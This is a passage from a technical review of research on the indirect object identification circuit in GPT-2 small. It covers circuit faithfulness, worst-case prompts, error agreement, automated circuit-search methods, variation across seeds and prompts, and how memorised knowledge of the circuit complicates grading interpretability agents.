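Reused heads can also receive different information from one prompt to the next. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for tracing a circuit on a single prompt, without ablations or replacement prompts. When a head attends from one token to another, the method splits the head's input into contributions from earlier components, each along a single direction that the head reads. It then removes the most important contributions one at a time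 until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the attention. Repeating this backwards from the output gives a circuit for that prompt.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits in GPT-2 small on indirect object prompts and found that they fell into clusters that depended strongly on whether the recipient or the subject came first. Heads received systematically different signals in different clusters. This fits the earlier evidence that the 26-head circuit scores differently on ABBA and BABA prompts, and it suggests that a single diagram for both orders combines two somewhat different mechanisms. However, they traced what causes a head to attend to a token, and that attention may have little effect on the answer. When they ablated some of these signals, performance on the task often changed measurably.

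*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) estimates the importance of every edge separately on each of 1,000 prompts that express the same task through different templates. It finds that different templates trigger different circuits in GPT-2 small, including on the indirect object task. It argues that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal" because people can invent templates without limit.

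The paper's most extreme case, two groups of circuits with almost no edges in common, comes from a different task, subject-verb agreement, so it doesn't contradict the large overlaps that Nainani and colleagues found. Circuits for single prompts will also differ more than circuits based on averages, because each omits edges that matter only on other prompts. Still, both 2026 papers support Wang and colleagues' suspicion that GPT-2 small uses slightly different circuits for different templates.

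### Worst cases among ordinary prompts

The circuit can also fail on prompts from the original task. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which the circuit's output differs most from the model's. For each of a million pairs of prompts, they kept the circuit's edges, replaced all others with values from the second prompt, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's and the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary.

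In one version of the test, the second prompt had the same place and object as the first but different names.

| KL divergence, same place and object | Indirect object circuit | Greater-than circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| 99th percentile | 2.49 | 0.33 |
| Maximum | 8.83 | 0.60 |

The greater-than circuit, which predicts a year later than a given one, shows that a circuit in GPT-2 small doesn't have to fail badly on its worst prompts. By contrast, the indirect object circuit's maximum error is more than 15 standard deviations above its mean.

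Extreme values depend on how many pairs the researchers test, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out how large a sample they needed. Suppose they draw *n* independent pairs, sort the divergences from low to high, and use the value at rank ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ as an upper bound for the true percentile *p*. This fails only if at least that many pairs fall below the true percentile. The probability that the bound holds is therefore

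F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p),

where F is the cumulative binomial distribution. For example, the 99.5th percentile of 1,049 pairs is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with a probability of 95%. The formula covers percentiles but not the maximum, so there could be prompts even worse than those in the sample.

The prompts on which the circuit does worst look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives away a necklace. The model's top answer is "Stephen", with a logit of 17.8, but the circuit's is "Jacob", with a logit of 21.0, more than six points above its second choice. In all ten of the worst pairs that the paper lists for this version, the model ranks the recipient first and the circuit ranks the subject first, so the circuit fails at the task it is supposed to explain. In three of the ten, the replacement prompt happened to contain the subject's name,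 so the test itself may have supplied the wrong answer, but this can't explain the other seven.

The circuit's performance also depended on the object in the prompt. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used eight objects, but "kiss" and "necklace" account for seven of the ten pairs, where chance would give two or three. Across all the pairs, the circuit does especially badly with these two objects, though it also does badly with some others. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they did not identify those parts.

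In their main test, the second prompt could also have a different place and object. They argue that this change should not matter if the 2022 account is right, because none of its steps depends on the place or the object, but the mean divergence rose to 5.15. This result deserves less weight for two reasons. First, KL divergence covers every token, so it penalises the circuit for not predicting that a person comes next, which the circuit was never meant to explain. In eight of the ten worst pairs, the circuit's top answer was "them". Second, the paper gives divergences above 13 for the other two pairs, where the circuit's top answer was the right name, and the listed logits cannot produce such values.

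### Accuracies of 80% and 99%

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, which compares the activations of GPT-2 small on successful and failed prompts, also finds that the object of the sentence has a large effect on accuracy. The model succeeded on 239 of 300 prompts (79.7%). It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gave away "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255. Across five random samples of prompts, overall accuracy was between 79.7% and 85.7%, and the failure rate for "the keys" was between 75% and 93%.

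The paper calls its accuracy consistent with the 2022 results, but the 99.3% from 2022 measures only how often the model favors the recipient's name over the other name. The audit lets the model write freely and counts a success only if the first word is the recipient's name, so "the" counts as a failure. Most of the failures on those prompts probably occur because "the" often follows "to" in English, as in "the keys to the car".

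The audit also says that its eight objects come from the 2022 paper. The eight objects that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list for their version of the original data do not include keys, and only "drink" is on both lists. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), GPT-2 small gave the recipient a higher score than the other name on every prompt in the test batch, with a mean logit difference of 3.73. With new places and objects, including "key", the mean was still 3.47. This makes it less likely that the word itself causes the model to favor the wrong person, although "a key" is not the same phrase as "the keys".

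The audit did not find an internal cause of the failures. A sparse autoencoder feature associated with cryptographic keys was 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. Removing it from the residual stream did not help, and the number of correct answers on the "keys" prompts fell from 3 to 2. The feature was the strongest correlate of failure in only one of the five samples. Its activity mostly reflects whether the prompt contains the word "keys".

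The audit did not ablate or isolate the 26 heads, so none of this tests them. A fair test of the circuit on the model's errors needs prompts on which GPT-2 small ranks the subject above the recipient, which are rare.

### Error agreement

Zhang and colleagues, who also re-measured the circuit's average faithfulness in 2026, collected such errors by running GPT-2 small on 100,000 test prompts. The model chose the subject on 884 of them. They then scored the circuit against the model's choice instead of the right answer, using two measures:

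- Correct agreement, A<sub>ok</sub>, is the share of the model's correct answers on which the circuit also chooses the recipient.
- Error agreement, A<sub>err</sub>, is the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer. With only two names to choose from, this is the share on which the circuit is also wrong.

A circuit that always named the recipient would match the model on more than 99% of all prompts but reproduce none of the model's errors. Its correct agreement would be 100% and its error agreement 0%.

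The 2022 circuit comes close to this pattern. With mean ablation, it matched 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors, about 134 of the 884. It gave the right answer on the other errors, so it lacked the influences that caused the model to make them. Its normalised faithfulness in the same test was still 0.956. Weighting the two agreement rates by how often the model is right and wrong gives an overall match of about 98.8%.

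Whether missing these errors counts against the circuit depends on its purpose. They occur on fewer than 1% of prompts, so missing them does little harm to an account of how GPT-2 small usually picks the recipient. But a circuit that succeeds on a particular prompt can't explain why the model failed on it. One could also argue that the errors come from unrelated processes that interfere with the task and deserve a separate explanation. Testing that requires finding out what the influences missing from the circuit act on.

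### Errors on close calls

The model's errors might also be cases where the wrong name's logit is only slightly higher than the right name's, so any small difference between circuit and model could reverse the answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues matched errors with correct answers on which the gap between the two names' logits was the same size to within 0.1. They found a match for 805 of the 884 errors.

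| Value inserted for other heads | Correct agreement, all prompts | Error agreement, all prompts | Correct agreement, paired prompts | Error agreement, paired prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over ABC prompts | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| Output on one ABC prompt | 91.2% | 40.6% | 71.3% | 40.0% |
| Optimal constant | almost 100% | 10.0% | 98.4% | 10.2% |

The circuit favours the recipient on nearly all close calls, whichever name the model prefers. Under mean ablation, it disagreed with the model on 85.2% of the paired errors and 5.1% of the paired correct answers. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the errors. If closeness fully explained the disagreements, the two rates would be equal.

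Closeness matters more under resampling, where pairing reduces the gap between the two agreement rates from about 50 points to 31. Some of the higher error agreement in that row is expected by chance, because the resampled circuit also chooses the subject on 8.8% of the prompts that the model gets right, and a circuit that makes more mistakes of its own will share more of the model's by accident.

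The rarity of errors does not seem to be the main cause either, at least in other models. Zhang and colleagues tested circuits on a set of science questions, about 40% of which Gemma-2 2B answered wrongly. A circuit with 1% of the edges preserved 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. This gap was smaller than on the indirect object task, but it remained even though errors were common.

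### Adding 63 nodes to the circuit

Zhang and colleagues next looked for what the circuit needed in order to reproduce the errors. They kept the 26 original heads at their published positions, left the MLPs running, and considered 3,574 possible additions. Each was an attention head at a particular position, such as head 0.3 at the recipient's name. Testing every combination was impossible, so they searched in stages:

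1. Give each omitted head output an adjustable setting between its average value (0) and its real value (1). Use gradients to estimate which settings would do most to bring the circuit's choices closer to the model's.
2. Test the most promising additions on all the training prompts, one at a time, in pairs and in larger groups, with every setting at exactly 0 or 1.
3. Keep the group with the best score, and repeat.
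4. Remove any additions that turn out to be unnecessary on a separate set of prompts.

The score for a circuit C, compared with the original circuit C<sub>0</sub>, was

J = A<sub>err</sub>(C) − 8 max(0, A<sub>ok</sub>(C<sub>0</sub>) − A<sub>ok</sub>(C) − 0.005) − λP.

The circuit can lose half a percentage point of correct agreement without penalty. Each further point lost cancels eight points gained on the errors. P is the average number of head outputs added per prompt, and λ is a small penalty for each, so the search also favours extensions that add fewer head outputs.

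The search added 63 nodes to the original circuit's 26. The researchers then tested this extension, without changing it further, on 26,000 more prompts, including 225 on which the model made an error.

| Circuit | Error agreement | Correct agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original 26 heads | 14.22% | 99.34% |
| With the 63 added nodes | 75.11% | 98.93% |
| Original with a constant bias towards the subject | 20.44% | 98.93% |
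| With random additions of similar structure | 17.33% to 41.33% | |

The extension reproduced 169 of the 225 errors, up from 32, but lost 106 correct answers. The net gain is only 31 prompts out of 26,000, so a measure of overall agreement would hardly change.

The controls rule out simpler explanations for most of the gain. One control added a constant bonus for the subject's name, which would have corrected the circuit if it had simply favoured the recipient by a fixed amount too much. A bonus that lost as many correct answers as the extension did raised error agreement by only six points. Restoring randomly chosen parts of the model also helped, with a median of 29.33%, but even the best random addition fell far short of the chosen extension.

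The improvement doesn't depend entirely on mean ablation. When the researchers replaced the remaining heads with values from single ABC prompts, the extension raised error agreement from 40.89% to 60.89% and correct agreement from 91.41% to 97.67%. It is less certain that the extension lowers correct agreement only slightly under mean ablation. On another 5,200 prompts, the drop was 0.85 points, more than the half point that the search had allowed.

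### How the omitted heads change the answer

Zhang and colleagues studied the 137 errors that the extension recovered and traced two ways the added nodes lead to the wrong name. Both work through heads already in the circuit.

In one example, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives away a bone. GPT-2 small answers "Courtney". Some of the added heads carry information about the object, "bone", which changes the queries of the S-Inhibition Heads and therefore how they read the information at the second "Courtney". Their altered output changes the queries of the Name Movers, which then attend more to Courtney and copy her name. The original circuit replaces the information about the object with an average and answers "Sara".

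To test the last part of this chain, the researchers took the change in what the S-Inhibition Heads pass on from S2 and inserted it into the original circuit only where the different kinds of Name Mover form their queries. This insertion alone reproduced the wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts.

The extended circuit gave the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts once the information that the added heads carry from the object's position was replaced with the corresponding information from a prompt about a snack. When the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs were held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Most of the object's effect therefore passes through the S-Inhibition Heads, although the other 39 corrections must not have depended on changes in those heads' outputs.

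This partly fills a gap from 2022, when Wang and colleagues found no earlier head with a significant direct effect on the queries of the S-Inhibition Heads. It may also explain why the circuit's worst cases depended on the object. The two results concern opposite failures, because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found prompts that the model gets right and the circuit gets wrong. But an account that treats "kiss", "bone" and "snack" as interchangeable would leave out the object's influence in both cases.

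The other omitted computation begins at the recipient's name, where the extension restores five heads in the model's first attention layer (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10). Heads 0.1 and 0.10 are already in the 2022 circuit as Duplicate Token Heads, but only at S2. Together with later MLPs, the five heads change how the model represents the recipient's name, and so change the keys that the Name Movers match against their queries. In an example with Katie as the recipient and Vanessa as the subject, the ordinary Name Movers retrieve "Katie" less and the Negative Name Movers retrieve it more, and both changes favour "Vanessa".

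Inserting the changed keys at the recipient's name into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Inserting the keys from either mention of the subject, or from the remaining positions, reproduced none. Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, at least 18 of the 137 errors occur with either change alone.

This is compatible with the 2022 argument that the key at the recipient's name can't contain information about which name will be repeated. The key can still make some names easier to retrieve than others, which is enough to change the answer when the model's preference is weak.

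These traces weaken the argument that errors come from a separate process, because the missing influences enter through the circuit's own S-Inhibition Heads and Name Movers. But the traces cover only 137 errors and one possible extension. Even with 63 more nodes, 56 of the 225 test errors remained unexplained. The snack experiment doesn't identify which property of a word like "bone" makes GPT-2 small more likely to name the giver.

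## Circuits found by other searches and in other training runs

Calling a circuit incomplete assumes that there is a single complete one, but several different sets of components might explain the behaviour equally well, or GPT-2 small might use different sets for different sentences. Researchers can check for this by rerunning automated searches with new prompts, settings and models. The 2022 analysis is harder to repeat because it depended on extensive manual work by experts.

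### Removing edges one at a time

The best-known automated search is ACDC, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Conmy had also worked on the 2022 circuit. ACDC starts with every edge in the model and works backwards from the output:

1. Take the component nearest the output whose incoming edges are still untested.
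2. On one of those edges, replace the value that arrives with its value from a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further this moves the output from the full model's. If the extra change is below a chosen threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat until no edge is left to test.

When either of two components can produce the answer, ACDC discards the one it tests first, because the other still works, and then keeps the one it tests second. The resulting circuit works but omits a component the model uses.

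Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tasks whose circuits researchers had already found, including indirect object identification. They counted how many of the published circuit's edges ACDC recovered, and how many others it added, as they varied the threshold. Every head in the circuit they displayed for this task was among the 26 in the published circuit. But ACDC tended to miss the Negative Name Movers, and its results depended heavily on the threshold and the measure of performance. Missing these heads is unsurprising when the measure is the logit difference, because they lower it, and a search that keeps only edges whose removal hurts performance will discard them.

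When a search is scored against the 2022 team's circuit, any useful connection it finds that the team overlooked counts as a mistake.

### Faster searches with gradients

ACDC runs the model at least once for each of some 32,000 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass gives the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference responds to a small change in each activation. EAP multiplies this rate by the difference between the activation's values on the clean and corrupted prompts. If the values differ by 2 and the logit difference rises by 0.3 per unit, the edge's score is 0.6. Researchers usually keep the edges with the largest scores regardless of sign, so the circuit can include a component that works against the right answer.

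The estimate is inaccurate where the model's response is far from linear. A later version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran six search methods on the task in GPT-2 small for *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the paper behind the CircuitKIT software. Each method ranked the model's 156 heads and MLPs using 256 prompts, and the researchers tested the resulting selection on 256 prompts. They also compared each method's 15 top-ranked components with 15 heads from the 2022 circuit.

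| Method | 2022 heads among its top 15 | Faithfulness, corrupted values | Faithfulness, zero ablation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 66 s |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 87 s |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 140 s |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 3,322 s |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 63 s |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 25 s |

Fifteen components picked at random would include between one and two of the 2022 heads. The three gradient methods found nine or ten, which is good evidence that the main heads are not a product of one team's way of searching. But the methods are closely related (EAP-GP only changes the path between the two inputs), so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent methods would be.

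ACDC's poor result doesn't overturn the 2023 result. ACDC produces sets of edges that vary in size, and Seth and colleagues attribute its low scores to forcing those sets into a fixed number of components.

CD-T, which tracks how much of each activation comes from a given component, provides weak evidence for a second mechanism. Its selection was faithful and its top 15 components included none of the 2022 heads, but 12 of the 15 were MLPs. Wang and colleagues left every MLP running in 2022, and GPT-2 small fails the task without the first MLP, so ranking MLPs highly is not a mistake, even though it counts as one when the 2022 circuit is used as the answer key. The faithfulness scores also cover the whole selection, which may include 2022 heads ranked below the top 15.

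### Variation between repeated searches

A search can return different circuits for the same model and task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* measures this by drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, running the search on each set and comparing the resulting circuits in pairs with the Jaccard index. The index is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. Two circuits of 1,000 edges each that share 800 have an index of 800/1,200, or 0.67.

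The paper traces some of the variation to a flaw in EAP-IG, which multiplies the average gradient by the activation's total change. For example, an activation might rise from 0 to 10 in two steps, by 9 and then by 1, while the output responds only during the second step, with a gradient of 1. The activation's real effect is 1, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 10 by the average gradient of 0.5 and gets 5. A revised method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in its own step and gets 9 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. On a set of tasks that included indirect object identification, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much between repeats as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful. Where CEAP's circuits overlapped more, the extra variation under EAP-IG came from error in the search, not from the model.

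Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on this task in GPT-2 small with three random seeds and report a mean Jaccard index of 0.80. Two selections of equal size with that index share 89% of their components. However, they selected whole heads and MLPs, and a search over 32,491 edges can vary in many more ways.

### Different circuits from different prompts

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found that circuits derived from ABBA or BABA prompts alone worked poorly on both name orders. It also tested whether a circuit from one version of the task works on another. The seven versions are ABBA, BABA, a mixture of the two, prompts with three people, prompts with an added sentence, prompts with "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names, and passive prompts ("John was given a drink by"). For each version, the researchers used 600 prompts to find the most important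 5% of edges (about 1,600) and another 200 prompts to test them.

They then took seven pairs of versions, where the two versions in each pair differed in one respect, and tested each version's circuit on the other's prompts. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit scored lower on those prompts than the other version's own circuit did, by more than chance variation between test sets would explain. In GPT-2 small, this margin was 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the version.

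Of the seven pairs, six transferred in one direction only and one in neither. ABBA and BABA were one of the pairs, so at least one of those two circuits failed on the other name order. One-way transfer is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than failure in both directions, because one circuit may contain most of the other. Some of the versions are also hard for GPT-2 small, which got only 61% of the three-person prompts right.

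Another experiment in the same paper shows why a good score on a mixed set of prompts is not enough to determine how many mechanisms there are. The researchers combined indirect object prompts with a task in which the model continues a repeated list of names.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on indirect objects | Faithfulness on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.63 | 0.24 |
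| Repeated lists | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The mixed circuit did as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of its edges, 39% appeared only in the indirect object circuit and 32% only in the other task's circuit, so the search had merged two circuits. The original 2022 data mixes ABBA and BABA prompts, and an average score over both would hide a similar merger.

Franco and colleagues trace a separate circuit for every prompt and offer an explanation of how the ABBA and BABA name orders differ. Their circuits for GPT-2 small, with about 154 edges each, split cleanly by name order but showed no clear grouping by the 15 sentence templates. Name Mover 9.9 took part in the circuits for both orders, but it used very different information to find the recipient in each.

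In one of Franco and colleagues' BABA prompts, Jack and Kelly go to the garden, where Jack gives away a basketball. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 attends to that name because of the mark. In an ABBA prompt the recipient comes first, so the mark doesn't help, and head 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. The descriptions fit Kissane and colleagues' 2024 finding that the position signal depends on whether a name comes before or after "and".

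*Demystifying Variance* found that templates did matter, even in GPT-2 small. One method measures what makes a head attend to a token and the other measures what changes the output, so both results can be right. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, Franco and colleagues found that the circuits grouped by wording instead of name order. The number of circuits for the task therefore also depends on the model.

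### Circuit size and the faithfulness demanded

Even with the prompts fixed, a researcher must decide how much of the behaviour the circuit should recover. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) ranked all 32,491 edges with EAP-IG on 200 prompts, half ABBA and half BABA. Elimadi then restored the edges from most to least important, setting the remaining edges to their values from a prompt with the two names swapped, and recorded the first circuit size that reached each level of faithfulness.

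He measured copies of GPT-2 small that he had trained further on a billion tokens of web text. One had ordinary training, and another had adversarial training, in which the model also learns to predict text correctly after small, deliberately harmful changes to its word representations. Both still favoured the right name on more than 99% of prompts.

| Faithfulness | Edges, ordinary training | Share of all edges | Edges, adversarial training |
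|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 3.1% | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 3.1% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 12.3% | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 49.2% | 2,000 |

For the ordinary copy, raising the target from 85% to 95% increased the circuit from 3% of the model's edges to almost half of them, which is too many to draw. These figures show no natural boundary at which the circuit is complete and only irrelevant edges remain.

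The counts are upper bounds because Elimadi tested only certain sizes, and adding edges by estimated importance may miss a smaller combination that works as well. When the further training used different web text, the ordinary copy needed 8,000 edges to reach 95%, half as many as before. But the adversarially trained copy needed only an eighth as many edges as its counterpart at 95%, with almost the same accuracy, so the task alone does not determine how widely the computation is spread across a model.

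### Three heads that carry the answer

The smallest circuit anyone has reported for this task in GPT-2 small has three heads. It comes from He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, who used pairs of prompts that differ only in the repeated name:

1. Run the donor prompt, "Mary and John … Mary", for which the right answer is "John", and store what the heads write at the last token.
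2. Run the base prompt, "Mary and John … John", for which the right answer is "Mary".
3. At the last token, replace the outputs of a chosen set of heads with the stored ones.
4. Count a success if the model now prefers "John".

One search took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts. A set was sufficient if it succeeded on more than 90% of the prompt pairs. The smallest sufficient set in GPT-2 small had three heads. The search also tested all 144 heads individually and all 10,296 pairs of heads. None was sufficient, so three is the minimum for these prompts and this threshold.

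Three heads is far fewer than 26 because the stored outputs already contain the results of earlier computation. During the donor run, Duplicate Token and Induction Heads detected that "Mary" was repeated, and that information reached the end of the prompt before any outputs were copied. Nine of the 26 heads act at S2 or S1+1, where this experiment changes nothing. The heads outside the chosen set also keep running and respond to the change. The experiment therefore measures only how few heads carry the answer at END, not how the model works it out.

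In 2022, Wang and colleagues reversed the model's preference by swapping the outputs of the four S-Inhibition Heads alone, but they did not conclude that the circuit had only four heads.

He and colleagues repeated the experiment on five models with the architecture of GPT-2 small that differ from one another only in their random seed. In each of the five, exactly one pair of heads was sufficient. All six models were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate, so the difference does not show up in accuracy. It would be wrong to attribute the difference between three heads and two to the seed, because the five models agree with one another and share a training recipe that OpenAI did not use.

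Ten training runs of Pythia-160m are a better test of the effect of chance, because they differ only in their seeds. The answer passed through one head in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, no pair was sufficient, and the smallest sufficient set the researchers found had five heads. The number of heads can also change during training while the behaviour stays the same. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

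The size of the smallest set is sensitive to the 90% threshold, because a set that succeeds on 89.9% of pairs doesn't count. Small samples make this worse. When a circuit of a given size fell half a percentage point short of the threshold for sufficiency, ordinary estimates from 100 prompts wrongly put it above the threshold 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts did so 16% of the time.

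A list of 26 heads describes one trained network. The heads' roles may carry over to other models, as Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium, but the number of heads in each role can change between training runs.

### An answer key for AI agents

Researchers now also use the 2022 circuit to grade AI agents that do interpretability research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic. They gave it 20 prompts and a list of 18 heads, the published circuit without the Backup Name Movers, and asked it to describe what each head does. The agent could inspect attention, patch activations and write its own prompts. A second language model, GPT-5, then matched each description to one of the human explanations.

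Across six published circuits, the agent seemed competitive with human experts. But so did a simpler system that read a fixed set of results and ran no experiments, which made the researchers suspicious of the test. When they asked Claude about the circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. It got all the Name Movers, S-Inhibition Heads and Induction Heads right. Its list of Duplicate Token Heads wrongly included head 1.4, which isn't in the circuit, and head 2.2, which is a Previous Token Head. GPT-5 also showed signs of knowing the circuit.

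The problem was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the paper's terms, and gave imperfect answers.

To test whether the agent relied on memory or on the experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed those results with randomly shuffled ones. An agent that relied only on memory would do equally well however much noise they added. Performance held up until the shuffled results made up about 70% of the mixture and then fell sharply, so memory alone cannot explain the agent's performance. The stable performance before that point could reflect either memory or an ability to detect the pattern despite the noise.

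They also tried a test that doesn't require knowing the correct groups in advance. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They measured this change for every pair of heads, then scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by whether heads were more interchangeable with heads in their own group than with those in other groups. The 2022 groups from Wang and colleagues scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The score of 0.21 is modest, but it independently supports Wang and colleagues' grouping.

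### What disagreement between circuits shows

Error is the first explanation to rule out when two searches return different circuits. In the CircuitKIT comparison, the circuit ACDC selected preserved 21% of the behaviour on one test and 4% on the other, so its small overlap with the 2022 heads is weak evidence about GPT-2 small. Differences between repeated searches on fresh prompts from the same pool may also come from error, particularly if a better estimate of the same quantity reduces them.

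It is harder to establish that the model has redundant circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that four search methods, including ACDC and EAP, can each find several good circuits for one task with little overlap between them. It concludes that a task need not depend on one small, privileged set of components. This seriously challenges the idea of a single circuit, but a set of edges can do the task when everything else has corrupted values even if the model doesn't normally rely on those edges. A stronger test would remove each circuit from the intact model separately and then remove both. If the model can still do the task after either removal but not after both, the two circuits are real alternatives. The Name Movers and their Backups come close to meeting this standard, but no published result comes as close for two whole circuits for this task.

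Most of the other disagreements arise because researchers asked different questions. Three heads can carry the answer at END while 26 heads help produce it, and a circuit of 1,000 edges can be the right size for 85% faithfulness but far too small for 95%. ABBA and BABA prompts produce different circuits because they give the model different cues. Miller and colleagues make the same point about ablation, which they regard as part of the task's definition.

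GPT-2 small performs one definite computation on each prompt, but which heads count as "the circuit for indirect object identification" depends on the prompts, the ablation and the accuracy required. A mismatch with another circuit is therefore a weak objection to the 26 heads. The large gap that the greedy search found in 2022 is a stronger objection because the search used the original paper's prompts, averages and definition of completeness.
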